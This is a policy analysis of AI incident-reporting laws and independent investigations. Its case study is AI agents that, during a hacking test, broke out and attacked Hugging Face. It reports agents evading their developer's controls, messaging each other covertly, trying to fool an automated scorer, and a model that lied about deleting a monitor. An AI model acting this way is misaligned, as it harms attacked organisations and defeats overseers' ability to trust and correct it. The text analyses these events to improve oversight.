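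An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The liver damage in the pharmacy example would probably count, so EU law might require the developer to report a failure that it could keep private under California law.

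The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Signatories have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They can send a short first report and add to it later. The code also calls for a root-cause analysis, which neither state requires. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

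| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | The same | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What counts | Four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm | The same four | Death, or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days under the code |
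| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| What the public sees | Not the report; lawmakers get a yearly anonymised summary | A yearly report by the office | Not the report |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

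The New York penalties come from eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, which reported them when Hochul first signed the law. Only the European fine could be a serious financial loss for a company with OpenAI's revenue.

### The federal practices of October 2026

Three federal agencies have published a definition that fits the 2026 break-ins far better, but it creates no duty to report. They are NIST, which sets technical standards, the NSA, an intelligence agency, and CISA, which handles civilian cybersecurity. In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), they set out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains.)

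The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's limits on the task or the means of human oversight. The limits can be implicit, and the incident doesn't have to affect any outsider. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming such an incident.

According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask companies to meet any legal reporting duties, voluntarily share details of incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA, and inform the public as early as feasible where appropriate. They also ask companies to coordinate with affected parties. SB 53, by contrast, does not require a developer to notify an organisation attacked by its model.

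The definition excludes an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instructions. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the definition depends on whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. This distinction makes sense for researchers who study how agents behave, but it matters little to a company whose data the agent has taken.

An executive at the security firm Mitiga raises this objection in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* and also complains that the practices are written for laboratories and leave victims out. The complaint about victims goes a little too far, because the agencies tell laboratories to work with victims and to set up a channel for hearing from them. But a hospital or government office whose systems an agent has entered will find little in the document about what to do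 next.

The practices could become binding indirectly. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept federal guidance as a substitute for the state's reporting rules if the guidance sets standards that are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose to follow the guidance instead and then failed to meet it would break state law. New York's office can also approve federal alternatives, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

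### Senate bill S. 5601

Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on 29 September 2026 that would require some large AI companies to report to the Defense Department. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill would cover companies that hold or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total and that either have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has.

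These suppliers would have to report any known or suspected significant security breach of their models, such as theft, espionage or sabotage. They would have to report this information when they bid for a contract and update it at least every 90 days. They would have 72 hours to tell the department about anything that posed an acute national security risk, and the department would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees of Congress.

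The bill would therefore cover a spy copying a model's weights, even if no one was hurt. The Vanguard USA reported that the bill was still with the Senate Armed Services Committee in late October.

### Would the attack on Hugging Face have to be reported?

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The law's first three categories of reportable incident do not cover the attack, because nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

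That leaves deception, which Arnold and Llerena break into three parts. They wrote in July, before OpenAI published its technical report.

It is unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI. They went around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks like cheating. But Arnold and Llerena point out that the agents may have been using every available means to solve the task, and that nobody had said publicly whether they tried to hide what they did. OpenAI's August report described agents leaving each other messages on an improvised board. This is good evidence that they evaded controls, but an agent can do that without trying to mislead anyone.

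**Did it happen outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour?** Arguably, it did. OpenAI wanted to see hacking because it was testing whether its models could hack, but it designed the test to run in a closed environment and did not intend an attack on a real company.

**Did it show a materially increased catastrophic risk?** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest part to satisfy, because a data theft that did limited damage is far from mass injury. There is a decent argument that it did, since the law's list of conduct that can lead to a catastrophe includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. But the incident did not show that such an attack could cause harm on a catastrophic scale.

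All three parts must be met, so OpenAI could reasonably have decided that it had nothing to report. Under the other definitions the result varies:

| Definition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California: the three harm categories | Missed | No death or injury, and limited damage |
| California: deception | Unclear | Deception and catastrophic risk are both open to dispute |
| New York | The same as California | Identical definition, but not yet in force |
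| EU AI Act | Unclear | It depends on whether the harm to property was serious, or whether the agents reached personal data |
| EU code of practice | Probably met | Its five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks |
| Federal practices | Met | The agents took significant uninstructed actions and broke their operator's limits |
| S. 5601 | Unclear | The bill is mainly about attacks on models, but this might pose an acute national security risk |

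One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. This further complicates the European answer, because the Act ties its duties for general-purpose models to placing them on the EU market.

OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July. If all of these duties had applied, its report would have been due by 23 July in New York, 25 July in the EU and 4 August in California. OpenAI told the public on 21 July and said more than California's form requires, so the state laws would have added almost nothing in this case.

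The earlier warnings are a better test of what a reporting duty could achieve. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet when they should not have. That looks like a control incident under the federal definition, or at least a near-miss. Mandatory reporting based on this definition could have alerted officials weeks before the attack. California's current definition probably would not have required a report.

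October's monitoring failures come closer to California's fourth category. The Vanguard USA reports that Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company's GPT-6 Astra model "lied" when it denied having removed a monitor. Astra was doing ordinary coding work, not taking a test designed to make it lie. The first two parts of the definition are much easier to establish here than in the Hugging Face case, but OpenAI could still argue that one deleted monitor does not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

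### The case for a wider duty

The public seems to know about the three break-ins by Anthropic's models only because the company chose to disclose them. Anthropic found them by searching old records after OpenAI's admission. In one, its models had stolen data, and in another they had planted malware. If Anthropic had not looked, or had kept quiet, the public might never have learnt that its models were responsible. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about the hacking incidents only through such voluntary disclosures, but Hugging Face announced the attack on its systems before OpenAI did, and outsiders exposed the use of the German wiki and Google's incident.

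Arnold and Llerena add a more practical objection to the current laws. Deciding whether an incident is reportable requires knowing whether the model was deceptive and how much the risk has grown, but those are questions a report should help answer. Arnold and Llerena would instead have companies report whatever is most likely to change the government's or public's understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected event, an advanced hacking ability or a failed safeguard.

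The opponents' worries are reasonable too. California says OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 losses of control. If every laboratory had to file a full report on each such case within 72 hours, the paperwork could take engineers away from stopping agents, and a small state office might overlook an important report. A similar dispute has already slowed a federal rule on reporting ordinary cyberattacks. Congress passed a law in 2022 that would require critical infrastructure organisations to report these attacks within 72 hours. Industry objected to the scope, the cost and the overlap with other rules, and on 11 November 2026 the final rule was still under White House review, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026).

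Most of this is an argument against long reports on short deadlines. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company could send a simple notice at once, add the details after dealing with the incident, and report less urgent cases periodically. They also accept that a wide definition of an incident is suitable only if the reporting duty is light. That trade-off seems sensible, though somebody would still have to decide which cases are urgent.

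A reporting deadline does not help with incidents the company has not noticed. The Mitiga executive says that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. California's 15-day deadline would have started only once the tip was discovered. A duty that begins with discovery may also discourage companies from searching their records the way Anthropic and OpenAI did, because each old incident they find might have to be reported and could lead to a lawsuit. To avoid this, lawmakers would have to require monitoring as well as reporting.

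### What confidential reports can do

A company can tell an authority things that it could not safely publish. If an agent has found a flaw in widely used software, a public report would help attackers until someone fixes the flaw. California's legislature cited this kind of danger as its reason for exempting reports to authorities from the public records law. An authority that receives reports from several developers might also notice a shared weakness that none of them could see alone.

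California protects the reports only from public records requests. That confidentiality should make companies more willing to write frankly, but SB 53 has no clause that stops a plaintiff from demanding a report in a lawsuit or using it in court. The attorney general, who is already suing OpenAI over its testing, can share the reports with other agencies and is the only person who can sue over a missing one. A careful lawyer will therefore write very little in the "short and plain statement". Berman and Oberfield expect similar caution in New York, where a company can qualify its report by separating what it controlled from what a third party did.

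The authority also has to be able to use the reports it receives. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review reports but gives it no power to demand the logs behind them. The office may forward a report to the federal government, which has more expertise, but it doesn't have to. Arnold and Llerena warn that some state laws restrict such sharing, so a report on a model's dangerous behaviour could fail to reach anyone who understands it.

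Confidential reports do little to help the organisation that the agents attacked. By the Mitiga executive's count, OpenAI notified the Australian government 84 days after its agent entered the Medicare portal. A report to an office in California would have shortened that wait only if an official there had decided to tell the Australian government.

Other developers may have to wait even longer, because if a company does not publish an incident, they will first learn of it from the yearly summary. The state has promised to keep companies anonymous, but only a few train models this large, and a description detailed enough to be useful, such as one of agents attacking a site that hosts AI models, would identify the company. The state may therefore have to leave out the details that other developers need to find the same fault in their own systems.

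## Who should investigate, and what access do they need?

A company can fill in California's reporting form without finding out why its system failed. Somebody still has to look for the cause. It could be the company itself, outsiders whom the company invites, or a public body with legal powers. What they can discover depends largely on who controls the inquiry:

| | The company alone | Invited outsiders, as at OpenAI in August 2026 | A public body, such as the US transport safety board |
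|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope? | The company | OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions; OpenAI chose the dates | The body, within its legal mandate |
| Who holds the evidence? | The company | OpenAI, which supplied data on request | The company at first, but the body can demand it |
| Who may edit the report? | The company and its lawyers | The investigators, but OpenAI could remove non-public information | The body; companies may comment |
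| Who can compel testimony? | Nobody outside the company | Nobody | The body, by subpoena |

A company that investigates itself has the advantage that its engineers know the system, hold the logs and can start at once. OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face attack traced the misbehaviour partly to how the company had trained its models, which the outside investigators had agreed not to examine. Outsiders hired by a company can still criticise it, as Cruise's law firm did.

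Readers of a company's report can't tell what the company left out. When two senators questioned OpenAI about the attack in September, a spokesperson replied that it had conducted "an extensive investigation" and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). That was true, but OpenAI had not explained why its on-call staff let a hacking test continue after an alert in June, and readers had no way to make it explain.

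### Six days at OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders examine the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms they worked under. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research on a contract with METR. They took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models to analyse the evidence.

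The investigators had planned a single two-day visit. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and then about 200 more. Its staff had picked these by searching for signs of the break-in. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators sampled messages that the agents had sent one another and looked for the senders in the transcripts. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could find the sender of only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and put the coverage at roughly 30%.

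OpenAI invited the three investigators back twice. On the last visit it gave them a much broader set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time they traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them, and nearly all of the rest to a particular agent.

OpenAI deserves credit for granting access again, which it was not obliged to do. But if the inquiry had ended after the first visit, as planned, its conclusions would have rested on less than a third of the relevant activity. Even when a company selects evidence in good faith, an investigator who can't check whether it is complete has to trust that selection.

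### What the investigators could not ask

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. These dates excluded the agents' misbehaviour in training since May and their continued break-in at OpenAI itself after 13 July. The parties also agreed to exclude the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators could not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

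Six of the seven questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for such inquiries. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the nature of the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. Wijk and colleagues answered that it had, because the test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents with an impossible task looked for ways to cheat. The question was reasonable and the answer informative, but it was also the question most likely to draw attention away from OpenAI's training and towards a test that other people had designed.

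The answer to another question partly filled a gap in OpenAI's own report, which had not included the prompt. The investigators did not print the wording either, but they established that the prompt told each agent to use one specified weakness and warned that the agent would fail if it used any other method.

### Who could change the report

The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of the arrangement, but OpenAI could remove any other nonpublic information. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each cut. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

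The cuts still matter. OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, citing intellectual property. It also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI sent comments or redactions on 2, 12, 20 and 24 August, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

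Even an honest investigator has a reason to be gentle with a company if she needs to be invited back. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a bad experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. They say this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Few investigators would have admitted this, and there is no reason to think they hid anything important.

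OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo Research gives unfavourable findings more protection.

### A different account of the motive

Wijk and colleagues concluded from the inquiry that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. This corrected a common account, given in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Many of the agents were already confident that their own task was impossible, and an impossible task has no proper solution to steal.

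The difference affects what a developer should repair. Locking up the answers would do little about agents that were studying the scorer.

It also bears on whether the agents deceived OpenAI, which could decide whether California's reporting duty applies to such a case. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported that the agents had hidden their behaviour from the company's human workers. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that discussed tampering with their records were trying to trick the scorer, not people. The strongest examples of agents trying to look innocent to people were aimed at Hugging Face and other targets. The investigators say their searches could have missed clearer cases.

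### Was the access too narrow?

Politicians from both parties criticized the limits on the investigators' access. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, told Sam Altman that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" did not amount to public release, according to *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, objected that the investigators could not query the research prototype behind about 95% of the attack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

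OpenAI had cut off access to the model before the inquiry began and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution because the model had just attacked another company. But OpenAI says it encrypted the model, which suggests that a copy still exists, and it could have allowed supervised tests on an isolated computer. Without such tests, nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the model would do the same thing with different instructions.

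Hawley also cited the inquiry's findings to accuse OpenAI of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue. The findings could not establish this because, as MeriTalk points out, the investigators did not determine when OpenAI knew. OpenAI's own account of the June alert is much better evidence for the charge.

Most transcripts were extremely long, so Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the attackers, and wrote well over a thousand pages. One reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts, and the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose behaviour it was reviewing. The investigators did not catch it lying but doubt that they would have noticed if it had. They are therefore less confident in their account than they would be for a simpler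 incident whose transcripts people could read themselves.

A second model from another company might have caught some of these errors. More time would also have helped, although the three say they could not have done the work in six days without AI assistance.

### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR explicitly distinguished the inquiry from a full investigation. According to The Decoder, METR had published a proposal in late July for companies to log every incident in which an agent acts against its developer's or user's intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely.

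METR had earlier documented 44 such incidents at the major developers, too many for each to receive months of attention. It therefore also suggests narrower early inquiries that establish the basic facts quickly. The work at OpenAI was closer to one of these:

| What METR considers necessary for a full investigation | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
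| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for the main week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| An assessment of whether the remedies address the cause | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on the premises |

METR would also like investigators to run ablation tests, in which they remove part of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. Such a test could show whether the rewards OpenAI found in its training caused the behaviour or merely accompanied it. It would probably be expensive with a large model. Only the developer has the data and equipment, so an outsider would need permission to use them as well as to read documents.

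### The case for a federal investigator

A company can decline METR's proposal. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI argued in August that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and that somebody needed the power to investigate serious incidents (LawAI, 2026). In September he and his colleague Stephan Llerena argued for a federal investigator in a *Guardian* article quoted by Common Dreams. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the attack had done so with OpenAI's consent.

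One proposal is an agency modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The agency could compel documents and testimony, would have the staff and equipment to study the systems, and could bring in experts such as METR. An inquiry would need a clear trigger and would have to stick to the incident. One agency would take priority so that companies don't face duplicate investigations.

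Several public bodies already have some of these powers. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents about safety incidents and safeguards from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It also plans to seek testimony from their top executives, according to a source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. But the FTC is looking for breaches of consumer protection law, so it could decide whether OpenAI misled its customers without learning why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

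Members of Congress have asked more technical questions. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI missed a 24 August deadline to give House members its internal logs of the attack and handed over only some of them a week later.

What triggers an investigation would matter a great deal. Under the U.S. Code, the NTSB investigates railway accidents that involve a death or substantial property damage, with some exceptions, but it can choose which road accidents to investigate. A rule like the one for railways might exclude the Hugging Face attack, as California's reporting law may. Discretion like the NTSB has over road accidents would let an agency investigating AI failures choose a near miss that exposed something new and skip routine cases.

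### What the NTSB found after the Uber crash

In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator was behind the wheel. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated and published its final report in late 2019.

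The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and so failed to predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid false alarms. It had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving.

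The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she had been looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks inadequately and supervising its operators poorly. Uber had no dedicated safety manager and had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one some months before the crash. The NTSB faulted Arizona for weak oversight of testing, which neither Uber nor an investigator it invited would have had much reason to examine.

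Carl Macrae's 2022 study shows how others can use such a record. He found 24 sources of risk and sorted them into five groups: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people knew or didn't know) and cultural. Uber's engineers could have fixed the classification fault without addressing most of the other sources of risk. A researcher who wanted to do a similar study of the Hugging Face attack would have plenty of material on the agents but very little on the managers.

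The NTSB can subpoena witnesses and evidence under the statute reproduced in FedLexGraph's *Chapter 11*. Uber cooperated, however, so the case doesn't show that the agency needed this power to obtain these facts. The power probably works mostly without being used, because a company that knows the agency can demand its records has less to gain from refusing. Companies take part in NTSB inquiries and supply expertise, but the agency controls the process and determines the cause, according to PolicyRisk, an online reference site. In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from an inquiry into another crash for releasing information early, and continued without it. The METR and Redwood inquiry, by contrast, would have ended if OpenAI had withdrawn its invitation.

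The NTSB is slow, though. Its preliminary report can appear within weeks but usually contains only basic facts, and its conclusions can take two years or more, according to Signature Resolution (2025). Wijk and colleagues published six weeks after the attack ended. An AI developer may release several new models in two years, so a federal investigator would have to publish urgent findings before finishing its investigation. The NTSB also can only recommend changes, not order them, and it relies on regulators, companies and public pressure to bring them about.

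### Expertise, secrets and frightened witnesses

Most people who understand advanced AI work for the companies an investigator would examine. NTSB (2025) lists limited specialised AI talent among the barriers to using AI in its own work, and investigating how a developer trained a model would be harder. Hiring METR's staff for an inquiry, as Arnold and Llerena suggest, would supply some of the skill. These experts would also have a legal right to see the evidence instead of needing an invitation, though they might still worry about future access for their other work.

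A House bill would require independent security audits of the most powerful models by auditors the Commerce Department accredits, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. That could gradually increase the number of people able to do this work.

Governments have some experts of their own, but these may not be neutral either. LawAI notes that the UK's AI Security Institute, a public body that tests models, was among the organisations that had disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents by late August. An investigator should therefore be separate from agencies that run or regulate such tests, as the NTSB is separate from the aviation regulator whose mistakes may have contributed to a crash.

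Trade secrets are a good reason to limit what investigators publish, but a much weaker reason to limit what they see. OpenAI showed the three investigators unredacted transcripts and then cut material from the published text, so it evidently thought the risk of showing them was manageable. The important difference from an NTSB investigation is that OpenAI decided which of its own secrets to withhold. Federal law lets the NTSB publish a company's trade secret when health and safety require it, after giving the company notice and a chance to comment.

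Companies' fear of lawsuits is harder to remove. Federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of civil suits for damages, so a plaintiff can't use the board's conclusion about the cause as evidence, though she can still use the underlying facts. A similar rule would help AI companies speak more freely to an investigator without depriving people they had harmed of the evidence they need.

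Witnesses who talk to investigators can still be prosecuted. The Uber operator told the NTSB that she had not been using her phone before the crash, but records from a streaming service indicated otherwise. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged her with negligent homicide, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Someone in her position has good reason to be guarded, even when a subpoena compels her to appear, so investigators also need records to check her answers against.

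Employees of AI companies may be more afraid of losing their jobs. OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, its contact for METR and Redwood, and whatever its reasons, his former colleagues can hardly be sure what they may tell outsiders. A legal right to speak to federal investigators without the company's permission, and protection from retaliation, would at least remove that doubt when they speak to those investigators.

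## When has public disclosure led to a measured fix?

An investigation can establish why a system failed, but showing whether the repair worked requires measuring the fault in the same way before and after the company acts. Researchers did this with facial-analysis software in 2017 and 2018, and their comparison is probably still the best-designed of its kind for AI products. In 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues cited it and a study of American mines as examples of disclosure leading companies to reduce a risk.

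### The Gender Shades audit

In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and her co-author Timnit Gebru tested three products that labelled faces in photos as male or female. The products were from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++.

The standard test sets consisted largely of lighter-skinned men, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from photos of parliamentarians. According to MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*, it had 1,270 faces, roughly balanced by gender and skin tone. The worst of the three products tested mislabelled the gender of 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, where random guessing would mislabel about half. None mislabelled more than 1% of the lighter-skinned men.

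On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent the companies a version of the paper without company names. They gave the companies time to respond, as security researchers do, before publishing the names in February 2018. Naming several competitors at once put pressure on all of them, since a company that did nothing would look worse once another improved.

### The second test

On 21 August 2018, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji ran the same faces through the three products again. *Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) also covered products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Amazon was selling its product, Rekognition, to police forces, and Kairos was a small company that had commented publicly on the first audit.

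The gap in this table is the difference in error rate between the group a product handled worst and the group it handled best, in percentage points:

| Product | Named in the first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | about 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | about 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | about 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
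| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies had released new versions. Error rates fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women, and by at most 0.3 points for lighter-skinned men, whose rates were already close to zero. The improvement for one group therefore did not come at the other's expense. IBM was the quickest to release a new version, after 66 days, but it still mislabelled about 17% of darker-skinned women. Amazon's system mislabelled 31% of them.

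One of IBM's later remedies created a new problem. The company built a more varied facial recognition dataset of a million faces from photos that people had uploaded to Flickr. Those people could not have agreed to this use of their photos, because they did not know that IBM would make the dataset.

### Did the audit cause the improvement?

The three products almost certainly got better at this task. The before-and-after tests used the same faces, task and scoring, and the testers did not work for any of the companies.

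It is harder to say why the systems improved. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates, which is good evidence that the audit influenced them. Ruchir Puri, chief scientist of IBM Research, said he had answered Buolamwini's email "pretty much right away", according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). The gains were largest for the group the audit had highlighted, but that group also had the most room for improvement, so a general advance in the technology could have produced a similar pattern.

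Amazon and Kairos are a weak comparison because nobody had run the test on their products in 2017, so they may have improved just as quickly from a worse starting point. Their error rates in 2018 were lower than those of IBM and Face++ in 2017. The researchers also didn't choose the companies at random, and Kairos knew about the first audit. To isolate the effect of naming, they would have had to test all five products in 2017 and choose at random which to name.

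The audit probably caused much of the improvement at IBM and Microsoft. The evidence is weaker for Megvii, which said little about the audit in English, though the researchers did not search Chinese media.

The improvement also covered only one task, labeling gender. In 2019 the standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms and found that, when checking whether two photos showed the same person, many wrongly matched Asian and African-American faces 10 to 100 times more often than white faces, depending on the algorithm. A company could therefore have fixed its gender labels and still be selling the police a tool that wrongly matched photos of different Black women.

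### Amazon's dispute with the auditors

Buolamwini emailed Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, in the summer of 2018. When she and Raji published their paper in January 2019, Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, called it misleading. He set out his objections in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

Wood wrote that the researchers had tested an old version, since Amazon had made significant improvements in November. AWS had told customers about the update at the time in *Amazon Rekognition announces updates to its face detection, analysis, and recognition capabilities* (2018). His point is fair about what Amazon was selling by January, but it doesn't contradict the result from August. The update may have been partly a response to Buolamwini's email, though Wood didn't say so.

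Wood also objected that labelling a face male or female is facial analysis, whereas the police use facial recognition, which matches a face to a known person. *Note to Press* (2019), from the technology think tank ITIF, made the same complaint about news coverage. The two functions are different, but the researchers had compared all five products on the same one, and Amazon's did worst. A group of AI scholars including Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio replied that bias in one function is cause for concern in the other. NIST's results later supported the scholars about the industry in general, but those results are a poor guide to Amazon because Wood said that outsiders could not download Rekognition to test it separately.

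His third objection concerned the confidence score that Rekognition gives each answer. Amazon advised the police to ignore any match below 99%, but an earlier Amazon blog post, published with a police client, had used a threshold of 85%. *About Face*, by POGO, a group that monitors the US government, lists this among several inconsistent statements by the company.

Amazon had run its own test on more than 12,000 photos, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. Wood reported "no significant difference" in accuracy between the groups. This may well be true of the November version, and Amazon's sample was much larger than the auditors'. But he gave no error rates and didn't publish the photos, so readers couldn't check the result. He offered to work with the researchers and said they had not taken up earlier offers.

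In June 2019, Buolamwini told a House committee that she had experienced "corporate hostility" for publishing her research (*Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, 2019).

### Mines that had to report to investors

Unlike the audit, the mine study has a comparison group with a baseline. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding an unusual rule to a financial reform law. Mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission had to include their safety records in their financial reports, and to tell investors within four business days if an inspector found an imminent danger.

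The federal mine safety agency had already been publishing this information about inspections, violations and injuries on its website since 2000, usually within 24 hours of an inspection. Any effect of the rule would have to come from more people seeing it.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared changes after the rule took effect at mines belonging to the 151 registered companies with changes at mines whose owners did not have to file such reports. Anything that affected all mines equally, such as a new technology or a recession, would cancel out.

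Relative to the other mines, those covered by the rule had:

- 11% fewer citations for safety violations per hour of inspection
- 13% fewer injuries
- slightly lower productivity, which the researchers could measure only in coal mines

(The paper's summary puts the last of these at about 0.9% of labour productivity, but its introduction describes extra labour costs worth about 0.9% of revenue. These are different quantities, though both are small.)

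Christensen and colleagues give good evidence against the possibility that public anger after the explosion fell mainly on large, well-known companies and would have led them to improve without any rule. Fatal accidents had led to another mine safety law in 2006, which applied to every mine, and the two groups responded to it in the same way. Their records had also followed similar trends for the ten years before 2010. The work later appeared in an accounting journal as *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017).

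The financial reports gave managers a new reason to act, even though the figures were already public. Hardly anyone had looked them up on the agency's website, which ranked about 54,500th among American sites. The site also listed mines one by one, so readers had to work out which mines a company owned and add up the violations. The financial reports gave the total under the company's name, which made it difficult for executives to claim that they hadn't known.

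When a company reported an imminent danger, its shares fell by 0.41% on average and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that promised to invest responsibly. Both reactions were stronger than when the same kind of citation appeared only on the agency's website. The researchers consider these investor reactions one likely reason managers acted, but don't claim they were the only one.

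A similar disclosure rule for AI would probably do little until someone outside the company had counted the failures. Mining companies were passing on the findings of government inspectors, who visited each underground mine at least four times a year and wrote the citations themselves. Nobody inspects AI products like that, and the filings of Alphabet and others show that a company writing its own account for investors can satisfy the rules with a general sentence about harmful content.

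### ChatGPT's flattery

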